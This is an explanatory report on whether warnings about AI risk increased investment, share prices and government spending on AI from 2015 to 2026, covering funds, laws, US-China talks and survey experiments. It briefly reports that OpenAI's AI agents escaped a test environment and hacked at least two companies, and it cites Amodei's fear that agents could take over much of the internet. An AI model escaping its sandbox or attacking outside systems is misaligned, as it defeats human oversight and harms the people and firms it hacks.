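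Deals more than doubled in 2025, the year of *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but much of the money had been announced before these works appeared. In January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. On 31 March, three days before *AI 2027* appeared, OpenAI announced that it was raising $40 billion, about a fifth of the year's increase in private funding. Anthropic announced a $13 billion round two weeks before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out.

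Stanford HAI attributes the growth in funding to AI companies finally earning money. By early 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion. Funding also rose by 160 percent in the United States but by only 7 percent in Europe, where the same warnings were available. This is weak evidence that the warnings did not accelerate investment, since most of the companies worth investing in were American.

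Capital spending has stayed close to the trend it was on before the 2025 book and the employees' letter. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release, nearing half a trillion dollars* calculated that the five firms would spend $770 billion in 2026 if growth continued. The current forecast for four of them is $720 billion to $740 billion. Adding $32 billion for Oracle, the difference between Paasa's and Fitzgerald's totals for 2025, gives $752 billion to $772 billion for all five.

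It is too early to test properly whether the employees' letter affected investment. The four firms spent 77 percent more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 84 percent more in the third, but they had ordered most of the equipment before the letter appeared. Their combined forecast for the year hardly changed between July and October. Microsoft cut its own forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late.

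### What share prices show

Nobody seems to have published an event study of AI companies' share prices around the pause letter or the extinction statement. The closest study, *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026), sorted American companies by their ESG scores, which rate how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters, and measured abnormal returns from the day before ChatGPT's release to ten trading days after it. The worst-rated fifth lost 2.9 percent and the best-rated fifth gained about 1 percent. The gap was widest among companies with a lot of work that AI could do, and it depended most on how well companies protected data.

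ChatGPT's release was news about AI's abilities as well as its risks, so the economists repeated the test on Altman's dismissal in November 2023, which the press linked to a dispute over safety. Poorly rated companies again did worse, so investors seem to place a lower value on businesses that an AI accident could hurt. Because the study left out technology companies, it cannot show whether news of danger helps the companies that build AI.

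*Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) covers March 2004 to March 2024, a period that includes the main risk publications. It identifies days when the shares of fifteen AI-related companies all moved unusually far, in either direction, and excludes days that shook every industry. None of the twenty largest shocks fell in 2014, January 2015 or 2023. The only large shock of summer 2015 came on 17 July, the morning after Google reported strong results. One chart links a peak to an open letter against military AI, but scientists released that letter eleven days after the shock, on 28 July.

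This is only mild evidence that investors ignored the warnings, because ChatGPT's release is not among the twenty either. Under this method, shares in Salesforce and Tesla also do not respond at all to AI-specific shocks, a result Campos-Martins calls surprising. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, hardly respond either.

One warning clearly moved share prices in February 2026, when a 7,000-word memo imagined companies rushing to replace their workers with AI. Shares in DoorDash, American Express, Uber and Mastercard, all named in the memo, fell by 4 percent or more, according to Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026). Sellers must have thought the technology might work, so they took the memo as a sign of its power. But they sold shares in companies that AI might harm, and Axios does not report that they put the money into AI companies.

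### The falls of 2026

AI shares dropped sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 percent. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives similar reasons for the selling in October. The worry about returns was well founded, since the four big spenders had generated 70 percent less spare cash over the previous twelve months than in the year before.

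None of these accounts mentions warnings about extinction or loss of control. Such warnings may have had an indirect effect by turning voters against AI, but people also opposed data centres because of electricity bills and noise.

The timing of an earlier fall in share prices misleadingly suggests that fear of AI caused it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies. The employees' letter followed on 28 July, in a week when shares in some makers of memory chips were down by 30 percent. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, blames the fall on doubts about the profits from AI spending, made worse by forced sales by one heavily indebted investment fund, whose founder had himself written a famous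 warning.

### *Situational Awareness*, the essay and the fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on methods for controlling superintelligent AI. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that machines would be smarter than people by the end of the decade. He warned that nobody yet knew how to control such machines and that AI companies were failing to protect their secrets from China. The essay also gave readers an investment forecast, describing the enormous quantities of chips and electricity that companies would need.

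That September he started a hedge fund with the same name. His first backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and Daniel Gross, who had just co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

| Date | Reported size of the fund |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | $1 billion |
| October 2025 | $1.5 billion |
| December 2025 | $5.5 billion |
| July 2026, before the crisis | More than $20 billion, or about $45 billion |
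| End of July 2026 | About $10 billion |
| November 2026 | More than $10 billion |

The March and December 2025 figures come from the blog Residual Research, and the October figure comes from Goldman (2025), *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* gives the lower of the two peaks and the latest size. The higher peak, which Roytburg reports, may include borrowed money.

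The fund bet mostly on suppliers of electricity and computing power. Its largest disclosed holding in early 2026 was the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy (Fortune, 2026). The fund borrowed three or four dollars for every dollar of its own. When prices fell in July, its banks demanded more collateral, it had to sell shares to pay them, and the sales pushed prices down further. The investment firm Citadel bought most of the listed shares the fund held at a discount of more than 10 percent. In August American regulators sent several large banks subpoenas about the fund, which *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) was the first to report.

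In his letter to investors that autumn, Aschenbrenner reported a 65 percent loss for the third quarter but an 88.5 percent gain for the year to September. An investment of $100 in January would have been worth about $540 at the end of June and $188.50 three months later. He promised more caution: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

The essay made Aschenbrenner famous and gave the fund its name and strategy, so it probably helped him raise the money. It is less clear that the essay accelerated AI. Most of the fund's purchases were of existing shares, so the money went to the shareholders who sold them. The buying may have raised share prices and made it cheaper for companies like Bloom to raise funds, but the selling in July had the opposite effect. Gross and some of the other backers were already investing in AI and might have invested the same money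 in it without the fund. The essay's forecast of chip and power shortages also gave investors a much clearer reason to buy than its passages about losing control.

### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

Lee Vinsel blamed the industry's critics for "criti-hype." In 2026, many people accused the companies themselves of frightening the public to help sell their shares.

The timing of Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings looked suspicious. Anthropic filed preliminary papers for its share sale on 1 June, and three days later called for an internationally coordinated way to slow or pause AI. On 8 June OpenAI filed its own papers and proposed an international body able to slow development. The next day, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model so far. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out that the launches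 and filings were real commitments, while a company can ask for coordination without giving anything up.

Critics made different accusations about the warnings. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, who called the talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing" meant to address a public backlash. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's top adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would shut out competitors. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, thought that talk of distant threats drew attention away from job losses and surveillance. The warnings would be a direct cause of investment only if investors took "dangerous" to mean "valuable". Marcus, however, described an attempt to reassure people, and tighter regulation could well reduce total investment.

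There is little evidence that warnings of danger attracted investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a reported value of $965 billion about a week before it filed, so its June warnings cannot have attracted that money. Earlier warnings might have, but its revenue had been growing so fast that investors hardly needed another reason to invest. Even Aschenbrenner, who believes in the danger, justified his large stake in Anthropic with a sales forecast. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reports his prediction that the leading laboratories will together be earning more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If warnings raised the value of Anthropic's shares, the effect did not last, since the shares were trading as low as $73.85 a week after the company priced them at $83.

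Neither company answered The Next Web's questions about the contradiction. Both have argued publicly that the risks are real and that one company cannot slow down alone. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that "you want the option" to slow down. Some of the evidence supports them. OpenAI had been asking for an international authority since 2023, well before its planned share sale, and Altman says it paused training after the July hacking incident, which lost it time against competitors. American law also requires companies selling shares to describe serious risks, so some alarming statements are legal precautions.

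Altman called Anthropic's April announcement "fear-based marketing", but by late July he was telling officials that AI might need to slow down. He may have changed his mind after the hacking, or he may have found the same message useful.

### How much went to safety research

Warnings also brought money to AI safety research, and here the link is sometimes very clear. Within days of the January 2015 open letter that called for such research, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to fund it. The institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects that summer. Musk's gift equalled 0.04 percent of the value of that year's AI deals.

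After the two warnings of 2023, several leading AI companies and philanthropists created a fund for safety research with just over $10 million, about 0.01 percent of that year's private investment in AI companies. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research, again roughly 0.01 percent of the year's private investment.

These figures are for single programmes, not totals. Foundations make other grants, and AI companies do not publish what they spend on their own safety teams. The Stanford index does not give a total either, because it puts governance in the same category as infrastructure and AI models. But even if outside spending on safety in 2025 was ten times Open Philanthropy's offer, it came to little more than 0.1 percent of private funding, and 1 percent would have been $3.4 billion.

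Some worried donors spent more on building AI than on these grants. Musk's $38 million for OpenAI was nearly four times his 2015 gift to safety research, and Tallinn put $25 million into Anthropic's first round alone. The returns from AI companies could still shift the balance toward grants. Even at the low price of late November, the shares that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away were worth about $100 billion. One percent of that would be $1 billion, twenty-five times what Open Philanthropy offered in 2025.

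## AI warnings and government spending

Governments can spend far more on AI than any foundation, and they usually publish their reasons. But ministers choose reasons that will win support, so a document that doesn't mention the danger of AI isn't proof that nobody was thinking about it.

### Britain's summit and its supercomputers

In March 2023 the British government promised about £900 million for a very fast supercomputer and shared AI computing for researchers, saying they would help science and economic growth. The promise came a week before the pause letter, so neither that letter nor the extinction statement in May can have prompted it.

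In April 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a taskforce meant to help the country build and adopt large AI models. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth as chairman, an investor who had recently warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". Under Hogarth the taskforce concentrated on testing other developers' models for dangers, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. In this case the warnings seem to have shifted money and skilled people away from building AI.

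That month Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could do catastrophic harm. During the summit ministers raised the budget for the research computing pool from £100 million to £300 million. They said the new machines would help researchers test advanced models for safety, though they also mentioned drug discovery and clean energy. This is a rare case of a government citing the danger of AI as a reason to buy computing power. Even if the extra £200 million was all new money, it was less than a quarter of what the government had promised in March.

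The Labour government elected in July 2024 shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects within weeks, saying the previous government had never set aside the money. It later renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wanted the institute to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than on bias or free speech. In June 2025, the government revived a supercomputer project it had shelved, at a cost of up to £750 million, as part of a plan for economic growth. British spending on computing recovered while ministers were talking more about growth and less about safety.

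### America's plans for a race

Rivalry with China was a reason for American spending before the warnings of 2023. In July 2022 Congress approved about $52.7 billion for computer chip manufacturing and research, to stay ahead of China, create jobs and secure the country's chip supply.

President Joe Biden tried to pursue both rivalry and safety in AI. The full title of his October 2024 memorandum, preserved in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, lists advancing American leadership in AI and making the technology safe as goals. In the memorandum, Biden told officials to make data centres easier to build and to test new models for dangerous abilities.

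The following month the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The commissioners defined AGI as a system at least as good as people at every kind of thinking, but their recommendation did not mention the danger of losing control of it. Reuters quoted one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, as saying that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Helberg also advised the head of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the government.

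The commission gave no specific plan for the money. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar case for a race in *Situational Awareness* five months earlier, but he had also warned that nobody knew how to control superintelligent machines. If his essay influenced the commissioners, they adopted its argument about China but left out his warning about control.

Stargate, announced in January 2025, was privately funded, although President Trump presented the plan at the White House and offered to help with its electricity supply. OpenAI said the project would secure American leadership, create jobs and strengthen national security, and Trump mentioned competition from China. The day before the announcement, he had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety.

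In the foreword to *Winning the Race*, the White House's national AI plan published in July 2025, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The White House had evidently noticed the danger, but it did not use it to justify the race.

In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order for the Energy Department to combine government data and supercomputers into a platform for scientific AI (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. Trump cited scientific discovery, growth, national security and a "race for global technology dominance", without naming China. He compared the urgency of the effort to that of the Manhattan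 Project. The Energy Department hoped to double the productivity of American research within a decade (McKenzie, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, 2025).

The order mentions neither the danger of AI nor a sum of money. Much of the work depended on funds that Congress had not yet provided, so the comparison with the wartime project is better evidence of ambition than of spending.

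### China and the European Union

China's government made AI a national priority in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player at a match in China. Its plan aimed to grow the core AI industry to 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, by 2030. That figure was not a government budget. The planners cited international competition, economic growth and defence as reasons to develop AI. They also listed dangers, including lost jobs and threats to privacy and social stability, but as reasons to control AI rather than to build it.

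In May 2024 the Chinese government set up a 344 billion yuan fund (about $47 billion) for computer chips, and in January 2025 a 60 billion yuan fund for AI. In March 2025 it announced a state-backed venture fund meant to attract 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other new technologies. Officials emphasised growth and self-reliance.

American fears about Chinese AI may have indirectly increased China's investment in chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly because it feared that AI would improve Chinese weapons. The restrictions made foreign chips harder to buy, which gave China a strong reason to pay for its own, though they may also have made AI harder to build there in the short term. China had been subsidising chip companies since at least 2014, however, and would probably have continued anyway.

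In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament, and in the same speech offered AI start-ups access to the EU's public supercomputers. She cited the danger to argue for international rules, but justified the offer by pointing to Europe's lead in supercomputing. In February 2025 she announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By then her main reasons were competitiveness and research.

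| Programme | Sum | Danger given as a reason to build? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| British computing plan, March 2023 | About £900 million | No | Science, growth |
| British computing increase, November 2023 | £200 million | Yes | Safety testing, science |
| US commission's AGI proposal, November 2024 | None given | No | China |
| Stargate, January 2025 | Up to $500 billion, private | No | American leadership, jobs, security |
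| Chinese AI fund, January 2025 | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | No | Self-reliance, growth |
| EU gigafactories, February 2025 | €20 billion | No | Competitiveness, research |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | None given | No | Science, growth, security, global race |

Governments would probably have spent nearly all of this money without the warnings, because they already wanted growth and feared rivals, and ChatGPT showed them that AI was powerful. The warnings may have helped convince some officials of this too, but an official who learned it from a call for a pause would have little reason to admit it.

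### Laws that cite the danger

Danger appears much more often in laws that restrain AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. It is meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

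None of these laws limits how much a company can spend on AI. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. California's law includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support safe AI and widen access to computing, but the legislature would have to fund it separately.

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could find and exploit hidden security flaws. According to Axios, this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. PPC Land reported that in June Trump created a voluntary system for the government to review powerful models before release, less than a year and a half after he revoked Biden's order. The disclosure described both an ability and a danger, and it seems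 to have moved the government toward restraint.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's proposals

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by SmarterX). They did not ask it to slow AI down immediately. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Amodei, Sutskever and Shane Legg. OpenAI said the world might need to slow AI at some point, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

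One signatory, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project, as the commission had. But he worried that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies in July. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed that:

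1. outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help;
3. democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

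*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, and let the government block risky training. Amodei rejected a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wrote that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

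Washington was unreceptive. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reported that in September House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe. On 29 September Trump persuaded six companies to sign a one-page accord on outside evaluation and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as formalising self-regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's November proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

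On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had warned of human extinction, but Trump used the term to celebrate a technology that he expected to surpass the Industrial Revolution.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, accused Amodei of regulatory capture over his November proposals, meaning that an industry was shaping rules to benefit itself. A month earlier, Sacks had criticised a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill treated a model as frontier AI if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Sacks argued that this would eventually cover many start-ups, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported.

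The arithmetic partly supports his argument. A modern AI chip might do about 400 trillion useful calculations a second and cost $2 an hour to rent. At that speed, reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs roughly $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. An exemption based on revenue, like the one in New York's law, could solve this problem while keeping the rules.

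Critics on the left shared the suspicion but wanted stronger regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was asking for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Their complaint suggests that Anthropic was trying to limit its own obligations, whereas Sacks accused it of trying to burden its competitors.

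Capture would not necessarily accelerate AI. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, AGI arrives later and more safely when fewer companies share the same resources. Extra investment in the protected companies could cancel this effect. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine his proposals closely, but it does not show whether they would work.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

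The US and Chinese governments began discussing restraint while both were funding a race to develop AI. During a state visit by President Xi Jinping in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel but wanted Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that people must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the meeting contained that agreement.

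The talks did not limit either country's spending or the power of its models. A channel for reporting incidents could still make a misunderstanding less dangerous and give each side some practice sharing information.

### Why one claim supports both a race and a treaty

People on both sides of the argument describe AI as decisive. In September 2026 Bessent, worried about what a rival could do with the technology, said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Two days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who was worried that the technology itself might harm everyone, had written that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as Axios reported.

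A simple example shows how both conclusions can follow. Suppose two countries can build a powerful AI. If one builds it alone, it gains V and the other loses V. Building costs c, and if either builds, each country also suffers an expected loss of d from accidents. If both race with equal chances, the possible gain and loss of V cancel out on average, so each country is worse off by c + d than if neither had built. Both would therefore prefer a treaty not to build, however large V is.

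But each is also tempted to cheat. Suppose the other country detects cheating in time to catch up with probability q. The cheater can then expect (1 − q)V − c − d, so cheating does not pay if

q ≥ 1 − (c + d) / V.

With invented values of 100 for V, 10 for c and 30 for d, the treaty needs a 60 percent chance of detection. That rises to 90 percent if V is 400 instead, and falls to 20 percent if V stays at 100 but d is 70. A warning that mainly convinces governments of AI's power therefore raises V and makes a treaty harder to keep, while one that convinces them of a shared danger raises d and makes it easier. A warning that AI "could be decisive" can have both effects.

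Embedded evaluators and the tools the employees requested could make cheating easier to detect, but a secret Chinese or American military project would be much harder to check than a company that had agreed to inspections.

### What risk messages do to public opinion

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, a survey of 1,099 American adults published in 2025, found that people who thought AI was risky were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some of it, as were those who trusted the government. But the survey cannot show whether hearing a warning changes anyone's mind. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that awareness of AI did not directly lead to support for regulation, which depended more on whether people thought existing rules were adequate.

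Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the views people already held. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes an experiment that showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms such as bias. This is evidence against Meredith Whittaker's suspicion that talk of distant threats distracts the public. The experiment did not measure support for spending.

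Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, tested the choice between investment and cooperation more directly. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Some read an article urging the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and others read one warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. Respondents then rated proposals to invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

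The warning about an arms race reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, while the article urging Americans to stay ahead had little effect. This is the best experimental evidence on whether risk messages raise support for a national race, and it suggests they can lower that support. But a message that AI is dangerous might have a different effect if it didn't explain how racing adds to the danger.

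Of the respondents who wanted cooperation with China, 29 percent also wanted more investment in military AI, so a government could please them by pursuing both.
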